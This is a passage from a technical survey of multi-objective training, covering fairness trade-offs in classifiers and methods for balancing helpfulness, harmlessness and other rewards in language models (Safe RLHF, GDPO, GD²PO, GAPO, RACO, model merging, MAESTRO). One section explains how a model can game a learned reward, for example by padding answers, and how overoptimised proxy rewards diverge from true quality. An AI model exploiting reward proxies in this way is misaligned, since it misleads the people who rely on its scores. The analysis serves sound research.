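| CelebA (faces) | 0.820 | 0.773 | 0.692 | 0.726 | 0.607 |
| UTKFace (faces) | 0.858 | 0.846 | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.748 |
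| Adult (incomes) | 0.801 | 0.724 | 0.755 | 0.785 | 0.649 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.816 | 0.819 | 0.841 | 0.760 | 0.644 |

GFB did better than EPO on three datasets and slightly worse on COMPAS. The differences on UTKFace and COMPAS are much smaller than the variation between runs, and those on CelebA and Adult are about one standard deviation of EPO's scores. GFB thus at least matched EPO while training one model instead of ten.

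Sakata and Fukuchi also report an inverted hypervolume, measured from the best corner, which increases when a method produces poor models. GFB did best on all four datasets by this measure. The measure penalises dominated models that a user of EPO could discard, but it matters to someone who sets a limit and deploys whatever model comes out. GFB handles only two groups and yes-or-no decisions, and it does not cover equalised odds. Unlike the minimax method, it also requires each person's group at prediction time.

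### Is the trade-off real?

Demographic parity makes some error unavoidable when groups have different shares of qualified people. In the lending example, 60% of group A and 20% of group B are qualified. If a classifier accepts the same share r of each group, its error is at least |r − 0.6| in group A and |r − 0.2| in group B. These add up to at least 0.4, so the average error across the two groups is at least 20%, even with perfect information about who is qualified. Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework*, credit the general form of this bound to Zhao and Gordon.

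The bound measures error against the recorded labels, which may be wrong. Suppose 60 people in group B are also qualified, but biased records list 40 of them as unqualified. A classifier that accepts exactly the qualified people satisfies demographic parity and makes no real errors. Measured against the records, its error is 40% in group B and 20% on average, which is exactly the minimum error that fairness supposedly requires.

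*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes earlier work that calls the trade-off between accuracy and fairness a false notion if the test labels are as biased as the training labels. That work found that accuracy and fairness rose together when the test data had simulated fair labels. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed between 0% and 100% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, and found that this damaged fairness considerably more than having too few people from the group in the data.

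These experiments show that biased labels can create an apparent trade-off, but not how much of the trade-off in a real dataset comes from label bias. Researchers chose the fair labels in the simulation, but a lender rarely knows whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Martinez and colleagues assume the labels are trustworthy, so their method would preserve any bias in the records.

Group errors can also conflict because the data lack relevant information. Martinez and colleagues show that with unlimited data and model flexibility, and for common losses, the best prediction for an input is a weighted average of the groups' true probabilities. Each group's share of the average depends on the weight chosen for that group and on how common the input is within it. If the same loan application is equally common in two groups, but applicants have an 80% chance of repaying in one and 40%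 in the other, equal group weights give a prediction of 60%, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second. The conflict disappears if the lender has information that explains the difference, because the two probabilities then agree. It also disappears if the features reveal the group, because the model can then make a separate prediction for each.

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites work in which collecting more data or correcting for bias in existing data improved both accuracy and fairness. The two sides of the dispute are therefore partly discussing different conflicts. Better data can remove a conflict between group errors, but demographic parity still reduces accuracy when the groups truly differ in the outcome.

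### Small groups and new data

Fairness measures are noisy when a group is small. If a group makes up 5% of the data, 19% of minibatches of 32 people contain nobody from it. If 30% of its members are qualified, 62% of minibatches contain no qualified member and so provide no information about equal opportunity for that group. Moving averages such as CPT's reduce this noise, but they also affect the trade-off. When Du and colleagues raised the averaging weight for the fairness gradient from 0.80 to 0.88, the fairness loss fell and the classification loss rose.

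Small test samples also make fairness gaps hard to measure. If one group has 50 qualified test cases and a true acceptance rate of 80%, the standard error of its measured rate is about 5.7 points. Even if the other group is very large and has the same true rate, the measured gap will average about 4.5 points, because the gap is an absolute difference. Picking the model with the smallest measured gap from a front of many models therefore tends to select one whose gap looks small partly by chance. Özbulak and colleagues argue that assessing a whole set of models is more stable than assessing single ones. This helps when comparing methods, but a user who deploys one model still needs fresh data to check it.

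The front can also shift between training and test data. In Tanji and colleagues' experiments, every method was less fair on test data than on training data, though BADR's fairness dropped the least. When a network fits its training data perfectly, its training errors give almost no information about the trade-off. Zietlow and colleagues therefore recommend measuring each group's error on held-out data and collecting more examples from the group with the highest error.

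## How is a language model trained on several conflicting rewards?

A language model that refuses every request is harmless but useless, and some requests are dangerous to answer, so developers often score helpfulness and harmlessness with separate rewards. They may add others for correctness, format or length. Developers usually combine the rewards in a weighted sum, but they can also set a limit on one reward while maximising another, normalise the rewards separately, or use gradient balancing.

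### Reward models, RLHF, GRPO and DPO

A language model generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The product of the token probabilities is the probability π(y|x) of a whole response y to a prompt x, so the model is a policy in the reinforcement learning sense.

Some rewards come from a program, such as a check that the answer to a maths problem is right. There is no such program for helpfulness, so developers train a reward model on human comparisons of two responses to the same prompt. It learns a score r such that

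P(people prefer y1 to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))

where σ is the sigmoid function. A difference of 1 in the score means a 73% chance of being preferred. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to maximise

average reward − β × average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

The second average, called the KL divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty.

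A widely used training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives response j the advantage

Aⱼ = (rⱼ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict the reward instead of comparing responses within a group.

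Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a reward model nor new samples. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, it minimises

−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))])

This makes y⁺ more likely relative to y⁻ than it was under the starting model.

### Weighted sums and safety limits

With several rewards, the standard method replaces the single reward with the weighted sum w1 r1 + … + wm rm. The weights set how much gain in one reward offsets a loss in another. Suppose a full answer to a risky request scores 3 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, while a refusal scores −1 and 2. If the two weights sum to 1, the weighted sum favours the full answer when the weight on helpfulness is above 0.6.

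*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) sets a limit on harm instead. Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and also labelled each response as safe or unsafe using 14 categories of harm. One model learned a helpfulness reward from these judgements, and another learned a cost, which is positive for unsafe responses and negative for safe ones. Training maximises the average reward and uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep the average cost below a bound.

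Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but this is hard to enforce, so they constrained the average cost instead. If 90% of responses have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of 9, the average is zero and the constraint is met, although one response in ten is clearly unsafe. A stricter bound on the average reduces this risk. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy even the average constraint. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), later methods replace the average constraint with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO solves the constrained problem by supervised learning.

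### GDPO: normalising each reward separately

When there are several rewards, GRPO usually adds them up and normalises the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) shows that this can discard useful information. Suppose the model generates two responses to each prompt, and each response earns 0 or 1 for correctness and 0 or 1 for format. For one prompt the totals are 0 and 1, and for another they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases, although the better response meets one requirement in the first case and both in the second.

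GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. The advantages are then ±0.71 for the first prompt and ±1.41 for the second. A final step normalises these sums over the whole batch, which keeps the size of the updates stable as the number of rewards grows. Without this step, some runs failed to converge.

Separate normalisation also gives more credit for rare successes. Suppose only the first of four responses is correct, and only the second and third have the right format. The first three each have a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives each an advantage of 0.5. GDPO gives the correct response 0.63 and the two well-formatted ones 0.37 each.

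However, GDPO can't always distinguish between responses with the same total reward. Suppose three responses have rewards of (1, 1, 0) for one objective and (0, 0, 1) for the other. The normalised rewards are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), so if the objectives have equal weights, they cancel and every advantage is zero. The paper uses this example but states that GDPO would give non-zero advantages.

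The first experiment trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call external tools, such as search functions, with rewards for correct calls and correct formatting. The table gives percentages on a public benchmark, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
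| 3 billion parameters | Accuracy | 31.9 | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| 3 billion parameters | Correct format | 58.4 | 81.6 | 82.2 |

Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a simpler fix that also distinguishes totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2. With this change, the smaller model reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format.

The second experiment rewarded three models for solving maths problems correctly and for using at most 4,000 tokens. These are the results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

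| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Over the limit | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Over the limit | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Over the limit | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

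GRPO and GDPO both lost some accuracy on AIME in exchange for much shorter answers, but GDPO lost less. Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equal in one, so the paper's claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms" GRPO overstates its advantage in accuracy.

The third experiment trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to write code. The third reward is for code that runs without errors. The table gives averages over the four test sets.

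| Rewards | Method | Tests passed | Over the length limit | Code with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, length | GRPO | 60.9 | 12.3 | 21.0 |
| Tests, length | GDPO | 63.4 | 12.1 | 19.6 |
| Tests, length, errors | GRPO | 61.9 | 15.5 | 14.2 |
| Tests, length, errors | GDPO | 62.0 | 12.1 | 12.8 |

With two rewards, the model trained with GDPO passed more tests than the one trained with GRPO. With three, it passed about as many tests but wrote fewer overlong answers and made fewer errors.

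*LightningRL* also supports separate normalisation. In it, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models that generate several tokens in parallel, using one reward for accuracy and another for speed. Normalising the two rewards separately produced fewer near-ties between responses and made training steadier.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, credit the same idea to an earlier method, MO-GRPO, and show why it matters for constraints. If one response in ten violates a constraint, the standard deviation of the violations is 0.3. A task reward with a standard deviation of 1.5 varies five times as much, so it has far more influence on the total even if both have equal multipliers. Raising one multiplier also changes the standard deviation of the total, which rescales every other term. Normalising each term before adding them together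 removes both effects. In a grid world, a driving simulation and a maths task, this improved compliance with the constraints without hurting task performance.

### When the easy reward wins

In the maths experiment, the models reached an almost perfect length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. Liu, Dong and colleagues tried to protect correctness by lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5. On AIME, these reductions changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

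One possible reason is that GRPO can cancel the weights. If every response to a hard problem is wrong, only the length reward differs between them. A weight of 0.25 then scales both that reward and the standard deviation GRPO divides by, so the advantages stay the same. This can't fully explain the result, because GDPO, which applies the weights after normalising each reward, also responded only weakly.

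The remedy is a conditional reward, which pays for the easy objective only when the response meets the hard one:

length reward = 1 if the answer is short enough and correct, otherwise 0

With the ordinary rewards, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both get a total of 1. With the conditional reward, the short wrong answer gets 0, the long correct answer gets 1, and a short correct answer gets 2.

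| DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME | Accuracy | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7 | 12.3 |

After training with GDPO and the conditional reward, the model was more accurate than before and exceeded the length limit far less often. Averaged over five maths benchmarks, the conditional reward raised GDPO's accuracy from 68.9% to 70.3% but left GRPO's unchanged at 68.3%. The weights also became more useful, because lowering the weight on length now steadily increased the share of long answers.

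A conditional reward suits objectives with a clear order of priority. It can't be used to trade a little correctness for much shorter answers. It also gives the easy objective no training signal while the model fails at the hard one.

### GD²PO: discarding responses on which the rewards disagree

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO is still a form of reward weighting, so conflicting preferences can still interfere with each other. For example, a response with normalised advantages of 1.0 for one reward and −0.8 for another has a total advantage of only 0.2. *CorrGRPO* (2026) describes another normalisation that can follow GDPO's, but does not claim that it always helps.

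Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, remove such responses from the update. Their strict rule drops any response whose advantages have opposite signs. A softer rule keeps it if

|w1 A1 + … + wm Am| / (|w1 A1| + … + |wm Am|) > τ

With equal weights, the response above has a ratio of 0.2/1.8 ≈ 0.11, so GD²PO drops it at τ = 0.8. A response with advantages of 1.0 and −0.05 has a ratio of 0.90, so GD²PO keeps it. The method also makes smaller updates for prompts where it has dropped many responses.

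The table shows how often three models called tools correctly, in percent, averaged over five runs. The length reward here encouraged longer reasoning.

| Rewards | Model | GRPO | GDPO | GD²PO, strict | GD²PO, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, length | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5 | 50.9 | 53.0 | 52.4 |
| Correctness, length | Qwen2.5-3B | 61.2 | 61.6 | 62.9 | 62.4 |
| Correctness, length | Llama3.1-8B | 57.1 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
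| Correctness, format, length | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.8 | 55.3 | 54.5 | 56.0 |
| Correctness, format, length | Qwen2.5-3B | 60.4 | 60.5 | 60.8 | 61.0 |
| Correctness, format, length | Llama3.1-8B | 56.9 | 60.7 | 61.4 | 62.8 |

With two rewards, the strict rule beat the better of GRPO and GDPO by 1.3 to 1.7 points, but its results had standard deviations of 1.6 to 5.0 points, so the evidence that filtering helps is weak. GDPO scored lower than GRPO on two of the three models trained with two rewards, but higher on all three trained with three rewards.

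GD²PO also had the highest average scores for helpfulness and harmlessness on two models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average was 5.70 with the strict rule, 5.60 with GDPO and 5.43 with GRPO.

Filtering may remove information the model needs. A refusal of a dangerous request often has a positive advantage for harmlessness and a negative one for helpfulness, while a harmful answer has the reverse. The strict rule drops both, so the comparison between them contributes nothing to training.

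### GAPO: rescaling MGDA's gradients

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, apply MGDA to language models. To reduce MGDA's bias towards small gradients, their method, GAPO, first divides each gradient by a power of its length:

gᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖^p, with p = 1 or p = 2

MGDA then finds the shortest weighted average of these rescaled gradients. The gains are proportional to ‖gᵢ‖^p, so a larger p favours objectives with large gradients. For two conflicting objectives, the direction is the same as Nash-MTL's when p = 1 and PCGrad's when p = 2.

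GAPO uses only the last layer's gradients to save memory, so it can miss conflicts elsewhere in the network. Its theorem shows that the update improves every objective to first order unless the model is already Pareto-stationary. This does not prove the suggestion in the paper's abstract that training reaches a Pareto-optimal model.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The table gives average scores on two sets of prompts, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. Harmlessness is the cost with its sign reversed. Fast RL adjusts the weights on the rewards during training.

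| Method | Helpful, PKU | Harmless, PKU | Harmless responses, PKU | Helpful, HH | Harmless, HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% | 9.44 | −5.02 |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% | −2.53 | 13.07 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% | 7.62 | 5.70 |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8% | 12.37 | 8.54 |
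| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% | 10.90 | 8.22 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% | 12.56 | 9.82 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% | 12.87 | 9.58 |

Both versions of GAPO dominate MGDA, Fast RL and Safe RLHF on these scores. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Safe RLHF. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model already came close to meeting the cost limit, so the multiplier fell quickly and harmlessness barely improved. This is how a constraint is supposed to work, and a stricter limit would have required a larger improvement.

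To account for user preferences, a variant called P-GAPO scales every gradient to length one and adds them with the user's weights. This loses MGDA's guarantee, because the update can harm an objective with a low weight. It can also overshoot the requested trade-off. For the quadratics θ² and (θ − 2)², the scaled gradients are 1 and −1 everywhere between 0 and 2. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give a constant update of 0.2, which moves θ to 0, where only the first loss is minimized.

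In the experiments, different weights did produce different trade-offs, perhaps because the gradients were noisy and training was short. P-GAPO mostly beat a weighted sum of the rewards when the weight on helpfulness was 0.4 or 0.6, but did slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8.

### RACO: limiting CAGrad's correction

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACO, a method that needs no reward models. Each objective has its own preference pairs and DPO loss, and RACO combines the gradients of these losses with a modified version of CAGrad. It starts from the user's weighted gradient g0 = w1 g1 + … + wm gm and adds a correction of length c‖g0‖ in the direction p1 g1 + … + pm gm. CAGrad chooses the coefficients p to help the objective that gains least, which may be one to which the user gave little weight. RACO therefore caps each pᵢ at wᵢ, then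 scales the correction back to its original length.

Suppose the gradients are (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1), the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and c = 0.8. CAGrad's coefficients are about 0.11 and 0.89, and both objectives gain 0.50. RACO cuts the second coefficient to 0.2. The gains become 0.74 and 0.41, which is closer to what the user asked for.

The limit doesn't always work. In this example, with c = 0.4, CAGrad's coefficients are 0 and 1. Cutting the second to 0.2 has no effect, because the rescaling restores the correction to its original length.

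Chen, Li and colleagues prove that, with smooth losses, full gradients and a small enough step size, every limit point of training is a stationary point of the user's weighted loss L_w, and is therefore also Pareto-stationary. After T steps, the smallest squared gradient so far is at most

2 L_w(θ₀) / (η (1 − c²) T)

where θ₀ is the starting point and η the step size. An ordinary weighted sum of the DPO losses has the same stationary points, so the theorem doesn't show that RACO reaches better trade-offs. A second theorem shows that, for two objectives, the limit on the coefficients never weakens the guaranteed reduction in L_w at each step, compared with CAGrad without the limit.

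The first test of RACO used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with quality and brevity as the objectives. In 60% of the pairs, people preferred the longer summary. The two DPO gradients for such a pair point in exactly opposite directions, so any progress on both objectives has to come from combining different pairs. RACO had the best Pareto front on both Qwen3-4B and Llama3.1-8B, ahead of a weighted sum of DPO losses and AMoPO, another method that needs no reward model. The limit on the coefficients helped most when the user's weights were very unequal.

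For helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-5.1 compared responses from four models, with instructions to put harmlessness first. RACO's win rates against the two baselines ranged from 43% to 79%. It won more than half the time on every model when the weight on helpfulness was 0.8, but at least six comparisons at lower weights fell below 50%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 83 prompts, which would give a standard error of about 5 points, so many of the differences could be due to chance. The value of c was also tuned for each model family, and ranged from 0.4 to 0.8.

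### How developers combine rewards

Published accounts from 2025 and 2026 suggest that developers mostly combine rewards explicitly and rely on careful reward design. Girgis and colleagues report that developers of large models commonly set fixed weights by hand. They also say that Constitutional AI, a method for training helpful and harmless assistants, usually reduces its objectives to a single reward. According to Liu, Dong and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 combines rule-based outcome rewards with length penalties and rewards for keeping to one language, and its version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation.

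Separate normalisation is also easy to adopt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows that developers can turn on GDPO in TRL, a popular training library, with a single setting.

In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple (2026) train models to describe images, rewarding correct details, coverage of a reference description and good language. They normalise the three rewards separately and add them with fixed weights. The model receives the language reward only if its description's length is within a set range relative to the reference.

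An earlier model, CapRL-3B, shows why training on a single objective is risky. It gained 12.6 points on a test of how useful its descriptions were for answering questions, but lost 16.6 points when judges compared the descriptions directly. Its descriptions were three times as long as those of the model it started from. Apple's method gained 5.0 points on the first test and 30.2 on the second.

For a product at the online retailer JD.com, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, trained a model to pick out and explain technical terms on product pages. The five rewards covered output quality and customers' interest. Accuracy and completeness collapsed late in training under both GRPO and GDPO, so normalising the rewards separately did not prevent the collapse.

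The paper's own method, MMPO, reached 94.1% completeness, compared with 87.6% for GDPO and 83.6% for GRPO. MMPO smooths the rewards, then expresses the gradients in terms of perpendicular directions, starting with the gradients of the most important objectives. As written in the paper, this second step leaves the summed gradient unchanged. A later step, which limits the size of the update in each direction, may account for more of the benefit.

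These accounts cover one general-purpose model and several specialised systems, so they are weak evidence about how the developers of leading commercial assistants combine rewards.

### A front of learned rewards is a front of proxies

Reward models only approximate what people want. If a helpfulness reward model overrates long answers, a language model can raise its score by padding its responses. One language model can then dominate another on the learned rewards even though people find it no more helpful, or even less helpful.

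Stronger optimisation can make a learned reward less reliable. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which a fixed reward model supplied the true reward, in place of human judgement, and training maximised an imperfect copy of it. As the language model's KL divergence from its starting point grew, the true reward first rose roughly with the square root of that divergence and then fell. The points on a Pareto front with the highest learned rewards may therefore be the least trustworthy.

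*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) analyses the loss from training on a proxy reward and explains why averaging several reward models can reduce it. Averaging helps most when the models make different errors, because an error they all share, such as overrating long answers, remains in the average.

The scale of a learned reward is another problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that reward models learn from comparisons, so only the order of their scores is reliable. But fronts usually plot average scores, which depend on more than the order. Suppose one model scores 0 and 10 on two prompts, and another scores 4 on both. The first has the higher average, 5 against 4. Taking square roots keeps every score in the same order, but the averages become 1.58 and 2, so the second model now has the higher average.

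Li and colleagues' results show how much the choice of judge can matter. The reward models used to train GAPO rated its two versions nearly equal, with average scores over both objectives of 7.70 for p = 1 and 7.24 for p = 2 on PKU-SafeRLHF, and 11.19 and 11.23 on HH-RLHF. When GPT-4o judged the responses, p = 1 was clearly better. GPT-4o is also only a proxy for human judgement, but it played no part in training, so GAPO could not have learned to exploit its errors. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores in the GD²PO paper lack this check because they come from the same reward models used in training.

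Researchers can measure the distance to the true front only when they know the true rewards. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) used synthetic data with known rewards and found that existing alignment methods consistently failed to reach the front, while its own method came close. For real preferences, the nearest substitute is to have people judge the final models on prompts not used in training.

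## Can users choose a language model's trade-off after training?

The methods in the previous section fix the balance between rewards during training, so each run produces a model with one trade-off. To let users choose a trade-off, a developer can train a model for every preference vector, combine a few models on request, or train one model that takes the preference as an input.

### One training run per preference

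The standard baseline is multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), which runs ordinary RLHF on a weighted sum of the rewards, once for each preference vector on offer. With weights in steps of 0.1, even two objectives require 11 runs. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, measured 101.94 GPU hours for 11 runs on a 7-billion-parameter model.

MODPO, from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, replaces the reinforcement learning with a modified DPO loss. Suppose the data contain pairs in which y⁺ is more helpful than y⁻, and a separate reward model scores harmlessness. Let Δ be the quantity inside the DPO loss, β times the difference between the two responses' log-probability ratios, and let D be the harmlessness of y⁺ minus that of y⁻. MODPO minimises

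−log σ((Δ − w_harmless D) / w_helpful)

When the loss is at its minimum, Δ equals the weighted difference in reward. If y⁺ is better by 1 on helpfulness and worse by 2 on harmlessness, weights of 0.5 each give Δ = −0.5, so the model learns to favour the less helpful response. In theory, MODPO has the same solutions as MORLHF. It used about a third of the compute, but it still needs a separate model for each preference vector.

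### Merging the weights of single-reward models

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) trains one model per reward, all from the same starting point, and averages the models' parameters in the proportions the user requests. It mixes parameters as PaMaL does, but does not use the mixtures during training.

The method assumes that each reward of a merged model is at least the weighted average of the separate models' rewards. It also makes a much stronger assumption, that the merged models make up the Pareto front. On two summarisation tasks, merging produced fronts about as good as MORLHF's. The area between the front and an ideal point (lower is better) was 0.367 for merging and 0.340 for MORLHF on news articles, and 1.176 for merging and 1.186 for MORLHF on Reddit posts.

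An example from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, shows how the second assumption can fail while the first holds. A model has two parameters, x and y, and the rewards are

r1 = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² and r2 = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The best models for the separate rewards are (1, 1) and (3, −1). Merging them equally gives (2, 0), with rewards of −2 and −5. Both are higher than the separate models' average rewards of −4 and −10. But the model (1.6, −0.26) has rewards of about −1.96 and −4.13, so it dominates the merged model.

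Their method, Bone Soup, trains the models on mixed rewards instead. With weights of (0.6, 0.4) for one model and (0.4, 0.6) for the other, the equal merge is about (2, −0.58), very close to the best equal-weight solution of (2, −0.6). For other preferences, Bone Soup finds the coefficients that combine the two training weight vectors into the requested one, and merges the models with those coefficients. A request for (1, 0) needs coefficients of 3 and −2, which extrapolates far beyond the trained models and magnifies their errors. Training weights closer to (1, 0) and (0, 1) reduce this problem but bring back some of the original problem. Lee and colleagues found that Bone Soup's front collapsed when the larger weight was 0.6, the value the Bone Soup paper recommends.

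### Mixing next-token predictions

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, also train one model per reward, but combine the models' predictions. At each step, their method picks the token with the largest value of

π1(token)^w1 × π2(token)^w2 × … × πm(token)^wm

Suppose a helpful model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.1, while a harmless model gives them 0.05 and 0.8. With equal weights, the weighted geometric means are 0.17 for "Sure" and 0.28 for "Sorry", so the answer begins as a refusal. "Sure" scores higher once the weight on helpfulness exceeds about 0.61.

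The rule follows from the form of the RLHF solution. With a KL penalty, the best policy for reward rᵢ is proportional to π_ref exp(rᵢ/β). Raising each policy to the power wᵢ and multiplying the results therefore gives π_ref exp((w1 r1 + … + wm rm)/β), up to normalization, which is the best policy for the weighted sum of the rewards. This is exact for whole responses if every model is optimal for its reward, but choosing one token at a time is an approximation.

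The models must share a vocabulary but can differ in size. All of them must run for every token, although small adapters on a shared network reduce the memory needed. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, the method achieved an overall reward 12.8% higher than merging the models' parameters did. The method did worse than MORLHF at balancing harmlessness and humour.

### Writing the preference into the prompt

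*Rewards-in-Context* (RiC; Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trains a single model without reinforcement learning. It scores every response in the training data, writes the scores into the prompt, and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the response. A second stage generates new responses from prompts with ambitious target scores and discards those that fall below a threshold on every reward. A user can then ask for particular scores in the prompt.

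RiC uses the range of each reward to turn a preference vector into target scores. With two objectives, any objective with a weight of at least 0.5 gets the maximum as its target. The other objective's target rises linearly with its weight, from the minimum at 0 to the maximum at 0.5. If both rewards range from −2 to 3, weights of (0.8, 0.2) become targets of 3 and 0. Equal weights set both targets to the maximum, which may be impossible to reach when the objectives conflict, and the targets then don't specify which compromise the model should make.

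MO-ODPO, a 2025 method, puts the reward weights in the prompt. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the model generates two responses, and the DPO loss trains it to prefer the one with the higher weighted reward. The reward that varies most would decide most of these comparisons, so MO-ODPO first rescales the rewards using known bounds. It also needs a starting model whose responses differ on both objectives. In Lee and colleagues' reproduction, the models gave nearly the same trade-off for every set of weights, but the original work used a larger model, trained all its parameters and trained for longer.

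### Putting the preference into low-rank layers

*Panacea* (2024) builds the preference into the network. It adds a low-rank matrix to each attention and feed-forward weight matrix:

W = W0 + U diag(σ1, …, σk, s w1, …, s wm) V

The matrices U and V, the numbers σ and the scale s are learned, while the user's preference vector supplies the last m entries of the diagonal. Each objective therefore has its own rank-one addition in every layer, scaled by that objective's weight. Like LORPMAN, the design assumes that parameters changing linearly with the preference can follow the Pareto front.

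### How many models does each method need?

The table is for two objectives and 11 preference vectors. Lee and colleagues measured the GPU hours on BeaverTails, a set of questions that includes many dangerous requests. MAESTRO is their own method.

| Method | Models trained and stored | Models run per token | GPU hours | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 11 | 1 | 101.94 | One of the 11 vectors suits the user |
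| MODPO | 11 | 1 | not measured | As for MORLHF |
| Rewarded Soups | 2 | 1 | 18.53 | Merged models lie near the front |
| Bone Soup | 2 | 1 | at least 18.78 | As above, for models trained on mixed rewards |
| Multi-objective decoding | 2 | 2 | not measured | Token-by-token mixing approximates the best policy |
| RiC | 1 | 1 | 20.12 | The model can meet the target scores |
| MO-ODPO | 1 | 1 | not measured | The starting model's responses vary on both objectives |
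| Panacea | 1 | 1 | 20.37 | A straight line in the parameters follows the front |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 1 | 8.95 | One model can serve every preference |

MORLHF and Rewarded Soups each took about 9.3 hours per run, so MAESTRO's 8.95 hours is roughly the time needed for one ordinary RLHF run. RiC and Panacea took longer because they used extra stages or epochs.

### MAESTRO: choosing which preferences to train on

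MAESTRO, published in October 2026, puts a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and a description of each objective before the user's question. It trains the model with PPO on the weighted sum of the rewards. It differs from other methods in how it chooses the training preferences.

Most single-model methods draw preference vectors from a fixed distribution and maximise the average result, which can worsen results for rare preferences. Suppose 10% of the sampled vectors are hard to satisfy. A change that loses 1 point on those vectors and gains 1 point on the other 90% improves the training objective, because it raises the average by 0.8 points.

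The right distribution is also hard to guess. A Dirichlet distribution with both parameters set to 5 gives one objective more than 90% of the weight in only 0.2% of samples, compared with 41% when both are 0.5. In the experiments, setting both to 5 worked best of three fixed settings for harmlessness and helpfulness, but worst for humour and helpfulness, where the front collapsed.

MAESTRO therefore adjusts the Dirichlet parameters α during training so that the distribution shifts towards preferences with low returns. Each iteration has three steps:

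1. It draws 8 prompts and preference vectors, generates responses, and computes a return Rⱼ for each. To keep one reward's scale from dominating, it first replaces each reward by a smoothed rank within the batch, then takes the weighted sum.
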